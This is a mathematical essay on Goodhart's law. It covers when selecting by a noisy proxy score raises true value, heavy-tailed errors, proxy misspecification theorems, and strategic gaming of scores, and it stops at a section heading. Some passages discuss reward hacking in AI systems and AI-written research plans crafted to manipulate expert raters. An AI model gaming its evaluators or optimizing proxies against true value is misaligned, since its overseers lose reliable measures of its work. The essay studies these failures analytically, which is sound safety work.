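1. For ordinary true values, the weight approaches 1. If S(x) = x⁻³ and the threshold is 100, a system worth 2 has a weight of 1.06 and one worth −2 has a weight of 0.94, so selection barely separates them. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the system worth 2 would have a weight of about 10⁸⁶.
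2. Very low true values are rare, and their weights are below 1, so they add nothing in the limit.
3. Moderately high true values still need a fairly large error to pass. Because the error is subexponential and the value's tail is lighter, this combination is much rarer than one very large error.
4. True values near or above t pass with little or no help. The second condition makes them so rare that their contribution vanishes even after multiplication by their size.

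Mild selection raises the average value of the accepted systems, but as the threshold goes up, the accepted group comes to resemble the original population, with the same average. Some excellent systems remain near the threshold, but they make up a smaller and smaller share of the group.

Thomas and Kwa call this outcome catastrophic, which suggests something worse than it is. The decision-maker loses the whole benefit of selecting, plus the cost of the search, but the accepted systems are not worse than random ones. Independence guarantees this at every threshold. For any fixed error x, passing means that U ≥ t − x, and the average of U above a cutoff is never below its overall average. Since this holds for each x, it holds on average. (If the error depends on the true value, the guarantee fails.)

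The guarantee applies to all systems above a threshold taken together, not to those at one exact reading. Suppose the error is 0 in 99 out of 100 tests and +10 in the other, while true values are again normal with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 8 then almost certainly comes from a system worth −2 with an error of +10, so μ(8) is about −2. The average true value of all systems with readings of 8 or more is still slightly above zero.

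### Light-tailed errors

Conversely, Thomas and Kwa prove that if true values have a finite mean and no upper limit, and Pr(ε > t + 1)/Pr(ε > t) approaches 0 as t increases, then the expected true value given a score of at least t, E[U | P ≥ t], grows without limit. Normal errors satisfy the condition on ε, and the result holds however thin the tail of the true values is.

To see why, pick any level c and compare the systems worth less than c with those worth more than c + 1. A system in the low group passes the threshold with probability at most S(t − c), and one in the high group with probability at least S(t − c − 1). The ratio of the first bound to the second goes to 0 as t rises, so the low group's share of the accepted systems does too. The average value of the accepted systems therefore ends up above c or close to it. Since this holds for any c, the average grows without limit.

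Exponential errors fall between the cases covered by the two theorems. If S(x) = e^(−λx), the weight S(t − u)/S(t) is e^(λu), which doesn't depend on t. Beyond a certain point, raising the threshold therefore stops changing the mix of systems that pass. With normal true values of variance 1 and λ = 1, the average true value levels off at 1.

| Tail of the error | Tail of the true value | Average true value of accepted systems as the threshold rises |
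|---|---|---|
| Falls faster than any exponential (normal, bounded) | Any, with no upper limit | Grows without limit |
| Exponential | Lighter, such as normal | Levels off above the overall mean |
| Subexponential | Lighter by more than a linear factor | Returns to the overall mean |
| Any tail lighter than the value's by more than a linear factor | Subexponential | Grows about as fast as the threshold |

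The last row follows from swapping value and error in the first theorem. At extreme scores, the expected error then returns to its ordinary mean, and the true value accounts for nearly all of the score.

If value and error have the same distribution, symmetry makes μ(p) exactly p/2, whether the tails are heavy or light. With normal tails, most systems that score 100 are worth about 50. With heavy tails, about half are worth nearly 100 and the rest are worth close to nothing. The difference doesn't matter to someone who maximizes expected utility, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs a system to meet a minimum value.

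The condition requires more than a linear factor because a few systems with very high true value can raise the average substantially. Suppose the true value U has Pr(U > x) = x^(−3.5) and the error ε has Pr(ε > x) = x^(−3). Of the systems that score above 100, only about 9 per cent have a true value that high, but they alone raise the average true value to at least 9. At a threshold of 10,000, the share falls to about 1 per cent, but the average rises to about 140. The average therefore keeps growing with the threshold, even though a growing majority of the accepted systems passed because of error. It returns to the overall mean only if the exponents of the two power laws differ by more than 1.

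The relative spread of true values and errors matters less for power laws than for other heavy tails. If both follow the same power law with exponent 3, but true values are half as spread out as errors, about one extreme score in nine still reflects a high true value, however extreme the score. With tails like e^(−√x), the same halving makes the average true value fall back to the overall mean as scores become more extreme.

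### Two older results from statistics

In 1965 Bradley Efron gave a condition under which μ never falls, based on log-concave densities, which are densities whose logarithm never curves upward. Normal, exponential and uniform densities are log-concave, while power-law and log-normal densities are not. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on R^2* (Saumard and Wellner, 2017) states the general theorem that if two independent quantities have log-concave densities, the expected value of any function that increases with both never falls as their sum rises. Taking U itself as the function shows that μ(p) never falls as p rises, and the same is true of the chance that U exceeds any given level.

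Saumard and Wellner's proof shows that only the error needs a log-concave density, which helps an analyst who knows the instrument better than the population. The reason is that moving from a reading p to a higher reading q multiplies the relative weight of each true value u by h(q − u)/h(p − u), where h is the error's density. If h is log-concave, this ratio never decreases as u rises, so the higher reading shifts weight toward higher true values. The result also covers an error that is the sum of several independent log-concave errors, because such a sum is log-concave too.

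The faulty-test example fails Efron's condition. The logarithm of its error density drops steeply, then flattens near an error of 3.7, where faulty tests become the more likely source of the error. But it satisfies the light-tail theorem's condition, because even the faulty tests have normal errors. A light tail guarantees growth only in the limit, so a deep dip can come first. Log-concave errors rule out the dip but don't guarantee growth, as exponential errors show.

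Philip Dawid's *Posterior expectations for large observations* (1973) examines what happens to the posterior mean of U as a single reading goes to infinity. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the prior, the posterior mean returns to the prior mean, as if nobody had taken the reading. If the prior has the heavier tail, the posterior mean stays close to the reading. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) gives the general principle that heavy-tailed models usually resolve conflicts between sources of information in favor of those with the lightest tails.

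O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on models in which an estimate can return to the prior when a reading is extreme, which is usually considered desirable. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, the reading is 20, and the prior and the error each have a standard deviation of 1. A normal model gives an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is far from both the prior mean and the reading. Under a heavy-tailed error model, the reading is probably a mistake and has little effect on the estimate. This is a sensible safeguard when estimating one quantity, but it means that someone who searched through a million systems to find that reading gained almost nothing from the search. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs cover much simpler models than those statisticians routinely use.

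When true values are normal, a short formula gives μ(p) for any independent error. Tweedie's formula with value and error exchanged yields

μ(p) = m − Var(U) · d/dp log f(p),

where m is the mean true value and f is the density of the readings, as before. The expected value exceeds the mean in proportion to how steeply log f falls. With normal errors, log f falls more and more steeply, so μ rises. With exponential errors the slope settles at a constant and μ levels off. If the error density falls like x⁻⁴ and Var(U) is 1, the slope is roughly −4/p, so μ is about 0.4 above the mean at a reading of 10 and 0.04 above it at a reading of 100.

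### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead take the systems with the top fraction α of readings and examine how the correlation between U and P within that group changes as α shrinks toward zero. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation goes to zero, and a strong one if it turns negative.

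This correlation can vanish while μ is still rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that it goes to zero when value and error are normal, though extremely slowly. In the example with a mean of 50 and standard deviations of 10 for both value and error, the correlation is 0.71 in the whole population and 0.31 among systems that score 80 or more. Each extra point on the test still adds half a point of expected value. The correlation falls because the accepted scores are bunched together, while the true values behind them vary about as much as ever. It measures how well the score ranks the accepted systems, rather than how much they are worth, which is given by μ.

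A strong Goodhart's law appears when true values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. In one such case from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the standard deviation of the error is 1/256 of that of the value. As the acceptance threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted systems first rises, then drops sharply and returns to the average for all systems. Among accepted systems, score and true value become negatively correlated because power-law errors that exceed a large minimum do so by an average amount proportional to that minimum. Suppose the error density falls like x⁻⁴ and the threshold is 10. Systems worth 0 need an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass have an average score of 15. Systems worth 1 need an error of only 9, and those that pass have an average score of 14.5.

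El-Mhamdi and Hoang call further optimization harmful in such cases. It lowers the average true value compared with stopping earlier, but if the error is independent of the true value, that average never falls below what it would be without selection.

For power-law values and errors, they report a negative correlation whenever the error has the heavier tail. This needs a correction, because the constant in their formula, which they describe as positive, is positive only if the two exponents differ by more than 1. With exponents of 4.5 for the value's density and 4 for the error's, the constant is negative, so the correlation is slightly positive as it approaches zero. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the average kept growing when the exponents differed by only 0.5.

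El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that accepting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between value and proxy in the whole population. For a correlation of 0.99 this limit is 14 per cent, and accepting only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is too strict as a general rule because it comes from cases with bounded values and heavy-tailed errors. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the true values a power-law distribution too, with a density exponent of 7 against 3.5 for the error, the strong effect began only at about the top one in 4 million, while the formula gives a limit near one in 256.

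They could not analyze log-normal errors with bounded true values. Their numerical results suggest that the average rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Thomas and Kwa's theorem implies that the average must eventually return to 0.5, because log-normal errors are subexponential and a bounded value has no tail. Any second rise is therefore temporary.

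### Checking a tail in practice

A histogram of scores can't show whether a long tail comes from errors in the tests or from the systems' true values, however many scores there are. In the faulty-test example, the scores have a long, thin tail. Exactly the same distribution of scores would result if every test were sound, with an error of standard deviation 1, and one system in 100 came from a more variable group whose true values had a standard deviation of 10. But a system that scores 8 has an expected true value of 0.08 if the tail comes from faulty tests and 7.92 if it comes from the more variable group.

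Retesting the same systems can distinguish the two explanations. If the errors of the two tests are independent and average zero, the systems that scored p the first time will average μ(p) the second time. Systems that scored 8 would average about 0.08 on the retest if faulty tests caused the extreme scores, and about 7.9 if the systems were exceptional. Retesting can't reveal a flaw that both tests share, so detecting one requires cases whose true values are known.

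The simplest diagnostic for a sample of actual errors is the mean excess, the average amount by which errors larger than x exceed x. As x rises, the mean excess falls for normal errors, stays constant for exponential ones and rises for heavy-tailed ones. In the example, the mean excess for sound tests falls from 0.37 at x = 2 to 0.23 at x = 4. With the faulty tests included, it rises from 1.5 to 6.6 over the same range.

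The Hill estimator gives the exponent of a tail that looks like a power law. It averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest errors to the (k+1)th largest, then takes the reciprocal. Its standard error is roughly the exponent divided by √k, so it would be about 0.3 for the 100 largest errors from a tail with exponent 3. That may be precise enough to check whether the exponents of value and error differ by more than 1. But the estimator also returns an exponent for a log-normal tail, which doesn't have one.

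*Log-concave Probability Distributions* (An, 1995) proposes tests for Efron's condition that don't assume a particular family of distributions. The tests check consequences of log-concavity, such as an increasing hazard rate. The hazard rate at x is the density of errors at x divided by the probability that an error is at least x. If this rate falls in the tail, the error density is not log-concave and μ may start to decrease.

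These methods can all reveal problems within the range of the sample, but none can rule them out beyond it. A sample of 100 tests from the example has a 37 per cent chance of including no faulty test, in which case the errors look normal. A larger sample extends the range but can still miss rarer faults. If one test in 10,000 is faulty, a sample of 1,000 will miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time. At that fault rate, the expected value rises to about 2.7 at a score of 6, then falls to 1.1 at a score of 7 and 0.12 at a score of 8. The drop comes only about two points higher than in the example, even though the fault is a hundred times rarer.

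An analyst who sees no gross errors in n independent tests can say with 95 per cent confidence that gross errors occur in fewer than about 3/n of cases. For 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3 per cent. If a decision-maker then accepts only the top 0.1 per cent of scores, every accepted score could be a gross error even if the frequency of such errors is well below the bound. Trusting the top one in k scores therefore requires a sample of measured errors many times larger than k, or a reason, based on how the test works, why gross errors can't occur.

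Even when a limit theorem applies, the range of scores that will actually occur still needs to be checked. In the faulty-test example, the expected value grows without bound in the limit, but it is close to zero at every extreme score anyone is likely to see. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case with two power laws, the benefit disappears completely in the limit, but selection works well until it is stricter than about one in 4 million.

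Thomas and Kwa apply their result to plans for AI safety research that an AI system writes and people rate. Since nobody knows whether the true quality of such plans is heavy-tailed, they conclude that the safe course is to make the rating errors light-tailed. Retesting makes the error tail lighter. If two raters make independent errors and the decision-maker uses the lower score, a bad plan scores well only if both raters overrate it. The chance of an error above x is then the square of the chance for one rater, so a power-law tail with exponent 3 becomes one with exponent 6. That tail is still heavy, so the decision-maker may also want to limit how strongly they select for high scores, for instance with a penalty for moving too far from ordinary systems.

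## When the error depends on the true value

The weakest assumption in the theorems on extreme scores is that the error is independent of the true value. An analyst can check a sample of errors for heavy tails, but independence fails for ordinary reasons. For example, a test with a maximum score can't overrate a perfect system. Calibration doesn't remove the dependence, because a calibrated but imperfect proxy still tends to underrate the better systems.

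Readers of Thomas and Kwa's theorem objected more broadly that people choose a proxy because it tracks value in familiar circumstances, and it may behave differently elsewhere. Smiles usually indicate happiness, but a world full of smiling mannequins would have many smiles and no extra happiness. An expert's rating of a research plan is informative unless the plan was designed to manipulate the expert.

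Thomas and Kwa assumed independence to isolate the effect of noise, and because they knew of no simple alternative that allowed for dependence. They also expected that anything that inflates a rating enormously, such as very persuasive wording, would neither raise nor lower true quality much. That is plausible when a flaw in the rating takes no effort or resources to exploit, but less so when exploiting it diverts them from improving true quality.

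### Errors confined to some systems

Dependence between the error and the true value can matter even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Suppose true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for systems with true values between −1 and 1, and measures all other systems perfectly. The table compares this case with one in which every system has the same error distribution, with a standard deviation of 2.

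| Score p | μ(p) if all systems have the error | μ(p) if only systems between −1 and 1 have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.77 |

If the error has the same distribution for every system, μ(p) is p/5 and grows without limit. An extreme score then usually comes from a good system that was also lucky. If only mediocre systems have the error, μ(p) never exceeds 1, so extreme scores are less useful even though the proxy is more accurate for excellent systems. This happens because luck can no longer raise a good system's score. A system worth 0.9 has a 6 per cent chance of scoring 4 or more, while a system worth 3 has no chance. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the systems that score exactly 4 are really worth 4.

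μ(p) slowly approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, rather than returning to 0, the average of the noisy group. A system worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error than a system worth 0 to reach the same score, and with normal errors this advantage matters more as the score rises.

If the errors affect only systems worth between −2 and −1, selection does harm. Systems that score 6 or more are then worth about −1.26 on average, compared with 0 for systems picked at random. With independent errors, the accepted systems are never worse on average than random ones. This guarantee also holds when errors depend on the true value, as long as better systems are at least as likely as worse ones to pass at every threshold. That condition is weaker than independence, but it still ensures that the covariance between true value and the chance of passing can't be negative.

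### Jointly normal value and error

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence in full. In one, value and error are jointly normal, with covariance c. The conditional mean is then still a straight line:

μ(p) = m + k(p − m), where k = (Var(U) + c)/(Var(U) + Var(ε) + 2c).

When c = 0, k equals the shrinkage weight w. The table applies the formula to a population with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

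| Standard deviation of error | Correlation of error with value | k | Expected value at a reading of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 71.4 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 56 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 58.6 |
| 20 | −0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 42.5 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors do. This keeps k positive, because the covariance can't be negative enough to outweigh Var(U). Dependence then changes the slope, but expected value still keeps growing while the correlation among accepted systems vanishes, as with independent normal errors. They call this the benign Goodhart's law. They also report that a negative covariance raises the expected value, but this holds only under the same assumption. When errors vary more than true values, as in the lower rows, a negative covariance lowers the expected value and can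 even make higher scores predict lower true values.

They state more generally in their abstract that dependence "does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect" when value and error are both light-tailed. The example of confined errors contradicts this. If only systems worth between −0.1 and 0.1 have the noisy error, the overall error variance is 0.32, well below the variance of 1 for true values, but the expected value still levels off at 0.1. Light tails alone don't guarantee the benign result, which comes from joint normality, under which errors are equally variable at every true value.

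Their other case has a heavy-tailed error. True values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the lowest possible value is 0. The error is large mainly when the true value is small. For a system with true value u, the error is a constant times a positive power of Z, where Z is 1 plus an exponential random variable with mean 1/u.

1. A system worth u has Z above z with probability e^(−u(z − 1)), for z of at least 1.
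2. Multiplying by the density of true values, e^(−u), gives e^(−uz). Systems with Z above z therefore have exponentially distributed true values with a mean of 1/z.
3. The overall probability that Z exceeds z is also 1/z. So systems with errors above a given size have an average value equal to the probability of an error that large.

At extreme thresholds, nearly every accepted system passed because of its error, so the average true value falls toward 0 along with the probability of an error that large. If the probability of an error above x is x⁻², systems that score above 30 have an average true value of about 1/900. If it is x⁻³, the average is about 1/27,000. A lighter tail therefore makes the outcome worse, whereas with independent errors it makes the outcome better. This reversal happens because the example ties large errors to low values, so it isn't a general reason to prefer heavier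 tails. If the error had the same distribution but were independent of the true value, the average would fall back only to the overall mean of 1.

### Features that compete for resources

Dependence also arises when a proxy leaves out something valuable that uses the same resources as what it includes. Suppose true value is x + y and the proxy is x, so the error is −y. Among systems that use all the available resources, more x means less y, so raising the proxy also raises the error.

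*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of competition. A state of the world is a list of features, each with a minimum value. Raising any feature increases true utility but also uses more resources, and total resource use can't exceed a fixed limit. The proxy rises with every feature it includes but leaves out at least one. An optimizer changes the state, within these limits, until the proxy is as high as possible.

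They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one. That would increase the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, then flattens and falls quickly, ending below its starting level whichever two features the proxy includes. The best possible state has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. If no feature can fall below 0, the state that maximizes the proxy has 7.07 of each included feature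 and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Maximizing the proxy would therefore lower the total for a system that started at 16, with 2 of each included feature and 6 of each omitted one.

Their main theorem relates how bad the outcome can get to a compactness condition. Compactness means that, for any level of utility, the affordable states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set, even if one ignores the floors. Roughly, trading one feature for another indefinitely must eventually push utility below the chosen level. The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every omitted feature and every utility level, a low enough floor for that feature makes optimization end at or below that level.

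To see why compactness leads to this result, take any utility level.

1. Among the states at or above that level, some state has the highest proxy value, because the set is closed and bounded.
2. If the omitted feature's floor is low enough, the optimizer can lower that feature a little further and raise an included one, which gives a still higher proxy value.
3. The new state must lie outside the set, so its utility is below the chosen level. An optimizer that keeps improving the proxy ends up among such states.

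### Neth's objections and alternatives

Neth tests the theorem on an example with two features, x and y. Utility is x + y, the proxy is x, both floors are 0, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Along the frontier, where the limit binds, utility is x + log₂(20 − 2^x).

| x | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
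| 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

For a population of systems on the frontier, the last column is the conditional mean curve μ(x). It peaks where the two features are equal and then falls more and more steeply. At x = 4, y falls along the frontier at a rate of 4 units per unit of x, and at the far end the rate is 19.

Maximizing x leads to the last row from any starting point. Starting from (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the compactness condition holds. The floor on y prevents further losses. If that floor were −10, the final utility would be about −5.7. Neth therefore objects that the theorem shows only that optimization would be harmful if some floor were low enough, not that it will be harmful with the actual floors.

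The final comparison doesn't show how utility changes along the way. An optimizer might first raise x as far as it can without reducing y. From (2, 2), this raises utility to 6 at (4, 2), and further increases in x then lower it to 4.25. The theorems describe only the end of the process, not its path or speed.

Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. For instance, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) keeps all states in the same order, so maximizing the proxy does the same kind of damage. But every state that the available resources allow now has a utility of at least 0. The set of these states is unbounded if we ignore the floors, so compactness fails.

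He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start.

A full optimizer drives all omitted features to their minimum values. If Minimal Balance holds, the optimizer therefore misses the best state. If Actual Balance holds, it ends in a state worth less than the one it started in. In the example, Minimal Balance always holds because the best state has y = 3.32. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2), because the best state with y = 0 is worth 4.25, which is less than the value of (3, 3) but more than that of (2, 2). If x and y start equal, Actual Balance holds when each is above about 2.12.

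Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If the optimizer is certain to push an omitted feature to its minimum, saying that every state with the feature at that minimum is worse than the starting state is nearly the same as saying that optimization does harm. The condition is still useful because an analyst needs only to compare the starting state with the best state available when the omitted feature is at its minimum. This comparison requires only an ordering of states, while compactness depends on the scale of utility.

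Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible utility minus the final utility, which is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 in the example. Measuring and maximizing true utility would be worthwhile if doing so used up less utility than this. Actual proxy loss is the starting utility minus the final utility. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when starting from (2, 2).

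### Correlation in ordinary cases

One possible defense of a proxy is that it correlates well with true value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this correlation to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, which studies AI systems that learn to maximize a numerical reward. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking, as they define it, occurs when optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

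One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under a base policy that imitates human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed qualifies as a correlated proxy. The definition excludes proxies that were bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. But it allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that never arise under the base policy.

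The base policy serves as the reference population, and whether maximizing a proxy counts as reward hacking can depend on it. In Neth's example, suppose ordinary states are spread evenly over the whole feasible region. The correlation between x and x + y is about 0.6, and average utility is about 3.8. Maximizing x raises utility to 4.25, so this isn't reward hacking. Now suppose ordinary states are close to (3, 3), with x and y varying slightly and independently by equal amounts. Although the correlation is higher, at 0.71, maximizing x lowers utility from an average of 6 to 4.25.

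Correlation does give some protection if the optimized population stays close to the ordinary one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward that depends on r and on the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average, over the ordinary population, of (new frequency/old frequency − 1)². With gains measured in standard deviations of the ordinary population, the reasoning gives

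gain in true value ≥ r × (gain in proxy) − √((1 − r²)χ²).

The first term is the part of true value that the proxy predicts. The second term is the most that a change in frequencies can reduce the remainder, which is uncorrelated with the proxy in the ordinary population. Keeping the top tenth of a population gives χ² = 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. If readings are normal, the proxy gain is 1.75. A correlation of 0.9 then guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.27, but a correlation of 0.7 does not guarantee any gain. For the top hundredth, the correlation must be above about 0.97 to guarantee a gain. The bound allows for the worst possible dependence, so typical results will be better.

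### Proxies that are wrong in only a few places

Accuracy in almost every case doesn't rule out disaster either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it without limit drives expected true value down to its lowest possible level. They consider a finite set of states with true values on a scale from 0 to 1, where the values are not all equal and none reaches 1. A proxy that gives the worst state a score of 1 and every other state its correct value is then catastrophic, even though it is wrong about only one state.

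Their illustration is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, which are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that causes a crash, 0. If a proxy scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1, the crash has the highest score and is chosen. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a proxy that scored all but one of them correctly could still lead to the worst choice. Such a failure is harder when some states are perfect, with a true value of 1. No state can score above 1, so a catastrophic proxy must underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one, if true value takes at least three different levels.

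Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, for any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy differs from true value by more than α with a probability below β. The proof adds a spike at the worst state, narrow enough to satisfy this error bound. These theorems assume unlimited optimization and put no restriction on the proxy's shape beyond continuity and the error bound. They show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they do not establish how likely training is to produce one.

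Another of their theorems covers proxies that include every valuable feature but weigh the features differently. If the feasible states are bounded, there is such a proxy whose optimization guarantees a true utility of η or less exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. In Neth's example, the lowest utility on the frontier is 4.25, so optimizing a proxy that rises with both features can't do worse than that. Optimizing 20x + y leads to that minimum, but optimizing 2x + y leads to x = 3.74 and y = 2.74, where utility is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. The loss therefore depends on how wrong the weights are, while the theorem establishes only whether a proxy that does this much damage exists.

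### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give a highly capable AI agent for the result to be good. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer specifies the objective in advance, and the agent then learns about its environment and maximizes that objective. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which is higher than what an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective but no higher than what it would achieve by acting without any information.

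Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))].

Here q is the average true reward from maximizing the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability a is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments. The expression in brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so must identify enough good ones for at least one to be attainable.

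With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket comes to 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger requirements for an agent that maintains software, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracket to reach a terabyte with V = 0.5, q would need trillions of zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit. The theorem doesn't show that good outcomes are that rare, so the claim that the required size is prohibitive depends on a separate judgment about the world.

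The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so the value of one reveals nothing about the others, and that good outcomes are no more attainable than bad ones. A second version groups outcomes with a common reward into cells and uses the attainability of a whole cell, which can make the bound much smaller. If a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with an independent probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent, and 1/a drops from 1,000 to 1.6. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays enormous, but they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. Their conclusion is therefore much weaker for an agent that can generalize across many outcomes and has many separate ways to reach a good one.

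## When the measured systems respond to the measurement

An analyst can estimate μ(p) correctly and still get wrong answers from it later, because attaching rewards to a score can change which systems get which scores. Central banks had this problem in the early 1970s. They needed an intermediate target to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply whose relationship with nominal incomes had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant this as a humorous, throwaway line and based it on only limited observations.

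The usual explanation is that people who face a new target have a reason to change their behavior to meet it. Goodhart adds that the authorities also want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

### Selection and response

Selecting by score does not change the curve μ(p). In the running example, a system that wins a contest with a reading of 80 still has an expected true value of 65.

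A response to the score changes the curve itself. Suppose the decision-maker announces a prize for high readings, and one system in ten, regardless of its value, can then add 20 points to its reading. About 45 per cent of the readings of 80 now come from systems that would otherwise have scored 60 and are worth 55 on average. This lowers μ(80) from 65 to 60.5. The old curve was right for the old population, but it now overestimates these systems by 4.5 points. (When systems produce successors, repeated selection can also change the curve, since deception may be part of fitness.)

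The two effects are easy to confuse in historical data. The central banks chose measures with unusually stable records, and some of that stability was probably luck, so those measures would have tended to deteriorate more than the others even if nobody had responded to the targets. That would only bring them back toward the other measures, though, and would not make them less reliable than the rest.

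### A game between scorer and scored

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision-maker who knows that candidates will respond to being measured. Each candidate has a true value U and a gaming ability G, and the decision-maker can see neither. For a website, U could be its relevance to a search and G its owner's skill at search engine optimization. The decision-maker sees a score P and gives each candidate an allocation, such as a search ranking or a scholarship, equal to βP plus a constant. The aim is to minimize the average squared difference between the allocation and U.

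Candidates want a larger allocation. If raising the score by b costs a candidate b²/(2G), one more point costs b/G and earns β, so the candidate's best choice is b = βG. The score is therefore

P = U + βG.

Candidates game more when they are better at it and when the score carries more weight. Suppose U and G are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. (G is measured from its average because the constant in the allocation can cancel any inflation that all candidates share.) Then U and P have covariance 1, and P has variance 1 + β², so the best linear prediction of U from P has slope 1/(1 + β²).

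If the score carries no weight, nobody games it, so P equals U and the slope is 1. A naive decision-maker who measures that slope and adopts β = 1 causes so much gaming that the average squared error is 1, the same as from ignoring the scores. After seeing the new data, the decision-maker would lower β to 0.5. Candidates would then game less, and successive estimates would be 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73. These converge to what Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point, where the weight equals the best slope for the data it produces, β = 1/(1 + β²), or about 0.682. The average squared error there is 0.318.

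A decision-maker who can commit to a weight in advance does better. The allocation misses the true value by βP − U = β²G − (1 − β)U, so the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. This error reaches its minimum of 0.289 when 2β³ + β = 1, which gives a β of about 0.590.

| Policy | Weight β | Best slope for the resulting scores | Error even with the best slope | Extra error from using β instead | Total error |
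|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the scores | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commit in advance | 0.590 | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Keep updating | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Trust the old curve | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The committed decision-maker gives the scores less weight than their accuracy warrants, which adds 0.031 to the error. But the lower weight also discourages gaming, which makes the scores more accurate and removes 0.060. A small enough reduction from the fixed point always lowers the total error, because the weight there is optimal for the data and a slight departure from it adds almost no error. For instance, lowering β by 0.01 removes about 0.0063 of error by making the scores more accurate and adds about 0.0004 by underweighting them.

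### Why commitment is hard

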